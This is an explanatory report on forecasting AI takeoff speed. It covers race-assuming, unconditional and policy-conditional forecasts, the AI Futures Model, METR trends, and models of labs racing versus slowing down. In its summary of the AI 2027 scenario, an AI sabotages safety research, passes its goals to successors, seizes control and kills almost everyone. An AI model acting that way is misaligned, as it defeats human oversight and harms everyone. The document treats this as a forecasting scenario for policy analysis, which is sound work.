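# Conditional and unconditional forecasts of AI takeoff speed, and the strategies built on them

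## What is an AI takeoff, and what makes a forecast of its speed conditional?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research work to far surpassing humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The idea rests on a feedback loop. Much of AI research is software engineering, so an AI that can do the engineering speeds up the research that produces its successor, which then speeds up the research further. Some forecasters expect this loop to compress takeoff into months, while others expect scarce hardware, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks to stretch it over many years. The length of a takeoff also depends on what companies and governments decide to do, and forecasts differ a good deal in how they handle those decisions.

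### Where takeoff starts and stops

Forecasters measure the speed of an AI takeoff by choosing two milestones and estimating the time between them. This time is called the takeoff period, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a 5% threshold might reflect a single success, such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used a later window, from human-level AI to superintelligence.

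This choice can change the forecast considerably, even when the author and model stay the same. Davidson's median for his own window was three years, and it rose to five when he counted only the tasks involved in software and hardware research. His best guess for Bostrom's window was under a year.

Several papers from 2026 take their milestones from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The project's starting point for takeoff is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The usual end point is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, so the time from AC to TED-AI doesn't include the last part of takeoff.

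*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the group's estimate that AC to TED-AI takes a year and a half at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds the same 18 months into a small mathematical model, which gives some idea of how unevenly the progress would fall. Let F stand for capability, with 0 at AC and 1 at TED-AI. Then

dF/dt = θ · e^(ρF) · (xK)^ε

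K is the lab's compute (its chips, data centers and electricity), which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The term e^(ρF) represents the feedback loop, which makes research ten times as fast at TED-AI as at AC with the same compute. θ sets the overall scale. Solving the equation with these settings gives about 15 months for the first half of the distance and about three for the second, so a government that waited for the midpoint before acting would have used about five sixths of its time. The midpoint is defined on the model's own capability scale, which nobody can measure in a real system.

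All of this concerns what AI *could* do. In a blog post about his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson distinguished this "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's effect on the world. He guessed that if the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend, businesses would take around ten years to deploy it across nearly the whole economy, compared with about three years for the capabilities to appear.

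### Why the length matters

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a fast takeoff as an unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions about which systems to train and deploy. A faster takeoff leaves institutions less time to make these decisions. A regulator that needs six months to evaluate a model and write a rule can do so three times in an 18-month takeoff and twelve times in a six-year one. Developers also have less time to learn from each model. Some failures appear only after a model has been in use for a while, so developers may release its successor before they discover them. International rules probably take even longer than national ones, because governments need ways to check each other's compliance before they will agree to much.

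Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, argued in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. His colleague Thomas Larsen contrasted the "maybe a decade or so" of development that their plan aims for with "just a single year" on the present course.

More time does not automatically make a takeoff safer, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a danger that accumulates each month an AI system of a given capability is in use, so time spent at a dangerous level itself adds risk. The paper's model also allows safety research to continue while capability research stops. Extra months are valuable to the extent that people use them for safety research.

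### Three kinds of forecast

Someone who announces that takeoff will last 18 months might be making any of several claims.

The most common conditional forecast is probably the *race-assuming forecast*, which predicts what happens if current competition continues. Racing means that developers or countries advance as fast as they can because each fears losing to the others. The 18-month figure is a forecast of this kind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines full speed as the path of a lab that divides its compute in its usual way and faces no regulation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the usual division is half of the compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety, and the rest for customers. A board could decide to change those shares next quarter, and a legislature could change them by law. The claim that takeoff takes 18 months is therefore conditional on labs continuing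 to divide their compute this way and nobody stopping them, even if the forecaster doesn't write out the condition.

Forecasts often leave out their conditions. Davidson's blog post puts the step from human-level AI to superintelligence at under a year "absent humanity choosing to go slower". The short summary of his report gives the same estimate without those words, so someone who read only the summary could easily think the figure depends only on the technology. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its August 2026 forecast update that it had not been clear about whether its dates assumed that nobody would slow AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters were adjusting for such slowdowns, but some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none. Until the update, readers who saw two of the forecasters give different dates couldn't tell whether they disagreed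 about technology or politics. The group now makes its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

That wording is a little stronger than "if current competition continues", because a lab in a race could in principle go faster than it does. It still sells its services and loses months to ordinary disorganization. For most purposes, this difference is small compared with the difference between racing and deliberately slowing down.

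An *unconditional forecast* averages over everything that might happen, including the policies that the forecaster thinks governments and companies may adopt. Anyone betting on the date of TED-AI wants this kind. Davidson's estimate for his main window is closer to this kind. He put about 40% on a takeoff of more than five years, partly because people might become worried after the 20% mark and deliberately slow down. Another estimate in the same post rules out deliberate slowdowns. He was open about both assumptions, but a reader who copied the two numbers into one table would be mixing two kinds of forecast.

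A *policy-conditional forecast* is a forecast of what happens if a named actor adopts a named policy at a named time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, contains something close to one. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so it isn't claiming that the two governments will do this. Comparing the two dates gives an estimate of how much difference the decision would make. "A slowdown" is too vague a policy to forecast from, because a treaty in force before the first Automated Coder could work out very differently from one that governments sign a year after it.

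Put this way, a race-assuming forecast is the member of the policy-conditional family in which the policy is to carry on as now.

### Averaging over policies

The law of total probability ties the three kinds together:

P(T) = Σₐ P(a) × P(T | a)

T is the length of the takeoff period, and a ranges over a list of possible policies, exactly one of which will come about. P(a) is the probability of each policy, and P(T | a) is the forecast of T given that policy. Learning that a policy has come about is not quite the same as imposing it, which matters when estimating these terms. The left-hand side is the unconditional forecast. The forecast that assumes a race is one of the P(T | a) terms on the right, the one where a is racing.

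Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff lasts 18 months under racing and 70 months under a binding slowdown, and that the slowdown has a 15% chance. Averaging over the two scenarios gives a mean of 0.85 × 18 + 0.15 × 70 = 25.8 months. The median is 18 months, because racing has an 85% chance.

A planner might use these numbers to decide whether to fund a safety research program that needs 24 months to produce anything useful.

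The program has a 15% chance of finishing in time, but a planner who sees only the mean of 25.8 months would conclude that it will finish with nearly two months to spare, and fund it. Takeoff doesn't last 25.8 months in either scenario. If the labs race, the results arrive six months after takeoff has ended, and if the slowdown happens, they arrive 46 months before it ends.

With only the median, the planner cancels the program, pays for whatever can deliver within 18 months, and gives the slowdown no further thought. In most cases this will turn out to fit the facts. The trouble is that the median would be 18 months whether the slowdown had a 1% chance or a 49% chance. Imagine treaty talks that go well and double the chance from 15% to 30%. The mean climbs to 33.6 months and the median does not move at all. (A real forecast would spread each outcome over a range of lengths, and the median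 would then creep up a little. With a 15% chance of a much longer takeoff, it sits at about the 59th percentile of the racing forecast.)

A planner who has only the 70-month figure, perhaps from a paper that favors the slowdown, might set up institutions that take five years to mature. That is reasonable if the planner is confident that the slowdown will come and hold, but if the chance of that is only 15%, the institutions probably won't mature in time.

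With both conditional figures and the 15% side by side, the planner can consider whether to try to make a slowdown more likely. The two scenarios differ by 52 months, and each percentage point added to the chance of a slowdown adds a percentage point to the chance that the 24-month program finishes in time. Funding diplomacy, or the technology to verify a treaty, might therefore help the program more than funding it directly, though it might do nothing if the talks are hopeless. The planner can then investigate how much such funding would raise the chance of a slowdown.

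In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give governments much the same advice. They argue that telling a decision-maker an event has a 20 percent chance reveals little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

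### The planner inside the forecast

The formula takes P(a) as an input. This is harmless for a spectator, but for someone who can influence the decision, P(a) is partly a forecast of their own conduct. An official who hears "18 months" might decide that this leaves no time for a treaty and urge the country to race, which would push the chance of a slowdown below 15% and make the forecast more likely to come true. The same official might instead take fright and get a treaty signed, which would make the forecast fail. Such forecasts do reach officials. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. Forecasters sometimes hope that people will act to change the outcome. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no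 substantial deliberate slowdown", but they also called for an industry-wide pause, which would void that assumption. A planner who may change P(a) therefore has to estimate takeoff's length under each available option, including how others would respond to it, and can settle on an overall forecast, P(T), only after choosing.

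## What do published takeoff forecasts assume about racing?

Most published forecasts of takeoff speed assume a race. Before using one, a planner has to work out what its author held fixed and whether they averaged over possible policies.

### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed current forecasts come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has updated several times since. The model measures capability by effective compute, E, which is the amount of compute a company would need to match a given AI using present-day training methods. In simplified form:

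E = C · S

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R

C is training compute and S is the efficiency of the software, which rises as researchers find better algorithms. R is research effort, which combines the number of experiments a company can run with its "research taste", meaning its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. More capable AI raises R, which makes S grow faster. This raises E, which produces more capable AI.

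The forecast runs in three stages and uses the same formulas in all of them. The first ends at the Automated Coder, which the forecasters dated in the original version by extrapolating AI performance on coding tasks. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. The third continues through TED-AI to superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

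Better research taste can keep takeoff accelerating by itself if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With forecaster Eli Lifland's median settings, it improves slightly too slowly for this, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In many of the others, takeoff needs a growing supply of compute to reach superintelligence.

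The forecasters assume a growth path for the leading project's compute and human staff and feed it into their formulas. In December they projected slower growth in both than they had for *AI 2027*, which pushed their date for full coding automation back by about a year. They explained that chip production, investment, recruiting and energy might limit growth. All of these constrain a company that is trying to grow. The formulas have no term for a company that decides to stop or a government that makes it stop.

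The compute projection has a large effect on the length of takeoff. When one user changed a setting for how quickly coding ability improves, the time from AC to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer of the model concluded that the change lengthened takeoff mostly by delaying AC until compute was growing more slowly. (Kokotajlo partly suspects that a later takeoff would be faster, because so much compute would have accumulated.) The takeoff forecast therefore includes a forecast of spending, which depends on how hard companies compete.

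### What the forecasters add to the model

The forecasters adjust the model's results in their published forecasts. In December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year, and Lifland raised this to 30%. He raised the chance that this takes under three years from 43% to 60%. His main reasons were technical. AI might speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and the model includes none of these effects. Labs with plenty of AI labor might also turn to research that needs less compute.

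Lifland's adjustment changes the slow half of the forecast more than the fast half. It lowers the probability of a long takeoff, which is what would happen if companies or governments deliberately slowed AI. His 60% is best read as conditional on racing, whatever the group's supplement implied at the time. The forecasters handled slowdowns inconsistently, so readers can't correct the older figures by subtracting a standard amount.

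The reasons for the next revision were also technical. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had done well on coding tests, and both men now thought the underlying trend was faster. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what AC requires, from reliably doing coding tasks that take a person three years to reliably doing tasks that take one year. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

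In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on development proceeding as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than trying to weigh the odds of various slowdowns, which seems reasonable for people whose expertise is in software trends. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with the August update, gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The remaining 20% covers technical obstacles and errors in the model but not, for example, a treaty that delays AC until 2036, so anyone who wants odds for the actual world has to add that possibility.

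Halstead's adjustments to takeoff follow the same pattern. In three quarters of his simulations, he capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years to account for AI speeding up hardware production. In a quarter, he set a minimum of six months in case some research steps are hard to speed up. A political decision could lengthen takeoff beyond any of those caps.

The new condition also doesn't fully fit the model. The original model gives fixed shares of compute to training, experiments and running AI coders, but a company going as fast as it could would presumably change those shares as its needs changed. The August update did add an explicit simulation of the leading model's training run, which slowed the forecast takeoff somewhat and lets the group estimate the effect of cuts in compute.

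### Older models of the feedback loop

Davidson's 2023 model is now mostly of historical interest. It started from the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's blog summary of the report, his estimate of that gap ranged from one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four. In the model, impressive demonstrations would persuade investors to put more money into AI.

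With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI around 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, so he evidently underestimated the race. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In 2025 the research group Forethought examined whether progress in software alone could keep accelerating once AI fully automates AI research. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The acceleration could be especially rapid because better algorithms don't require new factories.

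The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* put the same idea into a formula. Let r measure the returns to research, and suppose that compute stays constant. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecasters' r values of 1.56 and 2.77 give b values of about 0.78 and 0.64. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes two months, all the later doublings together would take less than five more months, although in practice the software would approach its limits first.

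Holding compute constant takes the competition for chips out of the calculation, but an estimate in months still assumes that a company puts its new automated researchers to work on the next model. The formula gives only the ratio between one doubling and the next, which depends on r, a property of research that governments can't set by law. To turn that ratio into months, a forecaster also needs the length of the first doubling, which depends on how many automated researchers the company runs and what it tells them to do. If it assigned half of them to safety, the first doubling and every later one would take longer.

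### Scenarios with a race in them

A scenario can show political decisions that a mathematical model leaves out. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced the scenario as a prediction, "what we think the future of AI will look like", but stressed that they were highly uncertain.

In the story, China steals the leading American company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) in early 2027, as the company approaches full automation of coding. The theft cuts the American lead to a few months. Superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is automated. Before then, staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of government and company officials then votes on whether to keep racing.

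In one ending, the company keeps racing. The AI passes its own goals on to its successors, effectively controls everything by 2030, and kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down a little and switches to a safer design, which turns out to work.

AI 2027's authors considered the race ending more likely than the slowdown. Lifland told the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had tried for some time to write a slowdown long enough to succeed even if a few months of safety work didn't solve the problem, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The slowdown they published lasts only months, and race pressure remains strong throughout it. Both endings therefore forecast a race, one with a short interruption, and neither estimates how long takeoff would last under a binding treaty.

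A forecast written as a single story also tends to leave policy out. Lifland told AXRP that a writer who picks the most likely event for each month will end up with a story that is too normal, because an event with a 3% chance each month never gets picked. Over two years, that monthly chance compounds to about 52%. An emergency law could be such an event. The team tried to correct for this bias, but Lifland thinks they probably didn't go far enough. The absence of a strong government intervention from the story is therefore weak evidence that one is unlikely.

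Even the speed of takeoff in the story partly reflects how the team worked. They finished the numerical takeoff forecast late, when making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast did influence where they placed the milestones relative to each other, but otherwise it mostly explained reasoning already in the draft.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The race had also developed differently. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party consolidates China's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group thinks probably hasn't happened. One comparison can't show whether a weaker race contributed to the slower progress.

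*AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation that the AI Futures Project considers "plausible enough to aim for". It gives two dates for superintelligence. The 2030 date assumes a race, and the 2040 date depends on action by the American and Chinese governments. Axios reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries continue to develop AI slowly.

The later date also depends on political developments that the announcement doesn't describe. One commenter objected that the plan seems to require political leaders to see AI and competition with China as a single problem by 2028, when most politicians treat them as separate. The commenter also asked why a government that feared the AI companies wouldn't take them over. A takeover could lead to a slowdown or a faster national race, so omitting it could bias the forecast in either direction.

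### The British scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures without assigning them probabilities. It leaves out any policy intervention by the British government so that officials can use the scenarios to test their own policies.

Leaving out British policy matters little for takeoff speed, because the leading developers in the scenarios are American and Chinese. A similar omission in an American document would matter far more. The scenarios do include actions by other governments. In Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership and China has nationalized its AI sector. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Slow Burn has a similar slowdown, caused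 by limits on compute, data and current AI designs.

None of the five scenarios has governments deliberately slowing AI down. Cooperation also seems to have little effect on speed. On the office's scales of 1 to 5, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, although Augmented Growth scores 5 for global cooperation and Transformation Economy scores 1. Transformation Economy may reach that capability slightly earlier, in 2029. The only scenario with a takeoff, however, has an arms race and the lowest cooperation score.

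This pairing comes partly from how the office chose its scenarios. In 2023, combining the extremes of five uncertainties gave 32 possible scenarios. The office removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 scenarios keep most of that framework. An official who works through all five will never test a policy against a takeoff under international agreement, and might conclude that fast progress and an arms race always go together. The scenarios can't establish that, and the office offers them only as tools for exploring uncertainty.

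### Trend lines

Some forecasters extend a trend instead of modeling takeoff. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months.

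Extending the 3.6-month trend for three years gives ten doublings, so tasks become about a thousand times longer. This extrapolation assumes that compute will keep growing roughly as it did during the years that produced the trend, which depends partly on politics. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

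*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need compute, so in its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. This would double METR's latest doubling time to 7.2 months. Over three years, time horizons would double five times instead of ten, growing 32-fold instead of about 1,000-fold. The model may overstate the effect, because it assumes software progress can't take off without more compute. The paper's own forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, so the slowdown it studies comes from a company's budget. A treaty that limited compute would also enter the model as slower compute growth.

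Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that time horizons had started growing faster because companies had begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the AI learns from trial and reward. He expected growth to slow again as that spending became harder to increase. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is slightly shorter than the four months he was using in April, so growth hasn't slowed yet. If he is right, the trend steepened because competing companies decided to spend more at about the same time.

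The AI Futures Project now also extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC around May 2028. A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The group's median estimate is that this revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold growth.

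The three methods give similar dates for AC, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. This agreement is decent evidence only about what to expect if present conditions continue, because all three trends come from years in which companies were free to buy chips, train larger models and sell the results. A strict limit on training could disrupt all three trends at once.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably continue until 2030. It lists changes in the "societal coordination of AI development", such as a shift in investor sentiment, among the most credible reasons the trend might break. The forecast therefore depends on people's decisions as well as on chips and power plants, and Epoch AI is more open about this than most forecasters.

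The table sets out the main forecasts. An implied condition is one that the result needs, whether or not the forecaster mentions it somewhere.

| Forecast | Target | Stated condition | Implied condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 to April 2026 | Dates of AC, TED-AI and superintelligence | Unclear; the supplement implied an allowance for slowdowns | The leading project's compute and staff keep growing | Mixed, mostly race-assuming |
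| AI Futures Project, since August 2026 | The same milestones | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Companies keep their access to chips and customers | Race-assuming |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Superintelligence about a year after coding automation | The committee votes to keep racing | No outside power stops the race | Race-assuming |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | A slightly later superintelligence | The company slows down for a few months | A few months of safety work is enough | Policy-conditional |
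| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | The US and China act to delay it | Both governments keep to the deal for years | Policy-conditional, within a recommendation |
| Government Office for Science | The state of AI in 2030 | No British policy intervention | No government slows AI on purpose | Scenarios without probabilities |
| Davidson, 2023, main estimate | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Allows for deliberate slowdowns | Investors respond to impressive AI | Close to unconditional |
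| Forethought | Whether software progress accelerates by itself | AI has fully automated AI research | Developers put the automated researchers to work on better AI | Race-assuming, once put in months |
| METR's trend, extended | Length of software tasks AI can do | The trend continues | Compute and spending keep growing | Race-assuming |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizons up to 2030 | OpenAI's compute spending follows its own forecasts | No government limits compute | Race-assuming, with slower spending |
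| Epoch AI | AI inputs and capabilities in 2030 | Trends continue, with coordination named as a possible break | Investors and governments allow the growth | Race-assuming |

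## How far does takeoff speed depend on choices?

If takeoff would go at about the same speed without a race, a forecast loses little accuracy by assuming one. Whether the speed would be similar depends on how many of the things that affect it are decisions. Companies decide how much of their compute goes to capability research and which of their models may help with it. Governments can limit the supply of chips and electricity, and their policies on mergers and subsidies affect how many developers compete. Nobody can decide how quickly good research ideas become harder to find. Nor can anyone decide how much a better model would speed up work on its successor; a government can only forbid companies to use the model for that work.

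### What a smaller research budget does

The takeoff equation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, offers a way to put numbers on these decisions. A lab chooses x, the share of its compute K that goes to capability research, while θ, ρ and ε describe the technology. With capability, F, on one side and compute on the other, the equation reads

dF / (θ · e^(ρF)) = (xK)^ε dt

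Summed from AC to TED-AI, the left side is the total research that takeoff requires, a fixed number that no policy changes. The right side is the lab's research capacity summed over the same months. Compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, so this capacity doubles every twelve months. Over T months it adds up to a constant times √x · (2^(T/12) − 1).

A lab at full speed puts 50% of its compute into research and finishes in 18 months. A lab with any other share has to get through the same total, so

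√x · (2^(T/12) − 1) = √0.5 · (2^(18/12) − 1)

which rearranges to

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 · √(0.5/x)

If the lab halves its research share to 25%, the right side becomes 1 + 1.83 × 1.41, or about 3.59, and T is 22.1 months, only four months longer than with a 50% share.

Part of the explanation is ε, because half the compute still gives 71% of the research speed. The rest is compute growth. By month 6, a lab on 25% has as much research compute as a lab on 50% had at the start. If compute stayed constant, halving it would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 25.5 months. With compute growing, the lab has to go down to 7.7% to add a full year and reach 30 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper by Gan, describes this another way. A lab that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path exactly, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

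Labs can speed takeoff up less than they can slow it down. A lab that put 95% of its compute into research, 5% into safety and none into serving customers would finish in 14.6 months.

Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but governments can affect it. The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much that would matter. If compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, labs that kept half of it on research would take about 22.5 months, so halving the growth rate slows takeoff about as much as halving the research share. If compute stopped growing at AC, they would take about 32 months. Freezing data centers everywhere would be a drastic policy, as would cutting research to 7.7% of compute.

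### Why three labs race

The formula gives a length for any research share but doesn't cover why a lab would choose one share over another. Gan adds a danger and a prize to explain that choice.

The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI happens in a given month, if it hasn't happened already. It rises with the capability of the models in use and with the pace at which labs train stronger ones, and it falls with safety research. With 5% of compute on safety, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Adding up the monthly hazards over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

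Slowing down therefore lets labs reach each level with more safety knowledge, but it also means they spend more months with each dangerous model. With the baseline numbers, the added knowledge lowers the hazard more than the extra months raise it. If labs on 50% research all took one more month, cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083. Gan calls this the value of a month and writes it as 8.3%.

Three labs compete for commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end of takeoff. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out everyone's stake.

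Consider what one lab gains by finishing a month earlier. It gets its money sooner, which is worth 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year, and its better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. Against this it sets the danger its speed adds. That danger threatens all three labs, but the lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. It will therefore accept another month only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In symbols, it slows down as long as

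V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where V is the value of a month, N the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the prize to a head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's value.

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains a head start, and the industry as a whole bears all of the danger. The only remaining reason to hurry is the 0.25% gained by receiving money a month earlier, so slowing down raises the labs' joint profit until another month of takeoff removes less than 0.25% of hazard. At that point, the labs put 0.06% of compute into research and takeoff lasts 69 months.

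The table collects the results for different conditions. I­n rows with "about", the length comes from putting the research share into the arrival formula.

| Conditions | Share of compute in research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
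| Three labs, head starts half as valuable | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, each counting all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs, no reward for a head start | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap between 18 and 69 months comes partly from the contest for the prize and partly from labs' failure to count all the danger they add. The share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If labs first count all the danger they add, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

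The order matters this much because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect triples the weight of every private reason for speed, including the prize. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's share is 69% if it goes first and 20% if it goes second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted danger explains the larger part. A policy aimed at only one cause, such as liability for the harm a lab does to others, could still slow takeoff a good deal.

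In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open-source releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

### More competitors, and firms that can change their minds

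*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and with a higher risk of disaster. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

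In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but raise it when there are many. A limit on compute therefore delays AGI however many firms there are, but it doesn't always reduce the risk.

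Gan's result on the number of labs is more fragile than it appears in the table. It assumes that each lab contributes a smaller share of the industry's danger when there are more labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs can choose to do less research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases he checked.

Both models also have firms choose a strategy at the start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm is above it. When the firms are level, they both pause if they are only a little above the threshold and race if they are far above it. This suggests that the timing of a slowdown matters. Two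 companies might agree to wait early in takeoff but refuse later, even if their technology and the profits at stake were the same. Faster safety research doesn't rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### One careful lab, and the White House Accord

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% and the other two are free to choose their own level, they cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. The effect on speed is even smaller. Labs at 35% finish takeoff in about 20 months, so one company's near-total halt delays TED-AI by two months.

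Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what every surviving lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is relatively small. His baseline is exactly at the threshold between the two, where rivals don't respond at all. Nobody has measured this ratio, so a company can't count on its rivals to follow its example.

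The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows what companies were willing to promise together. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed.

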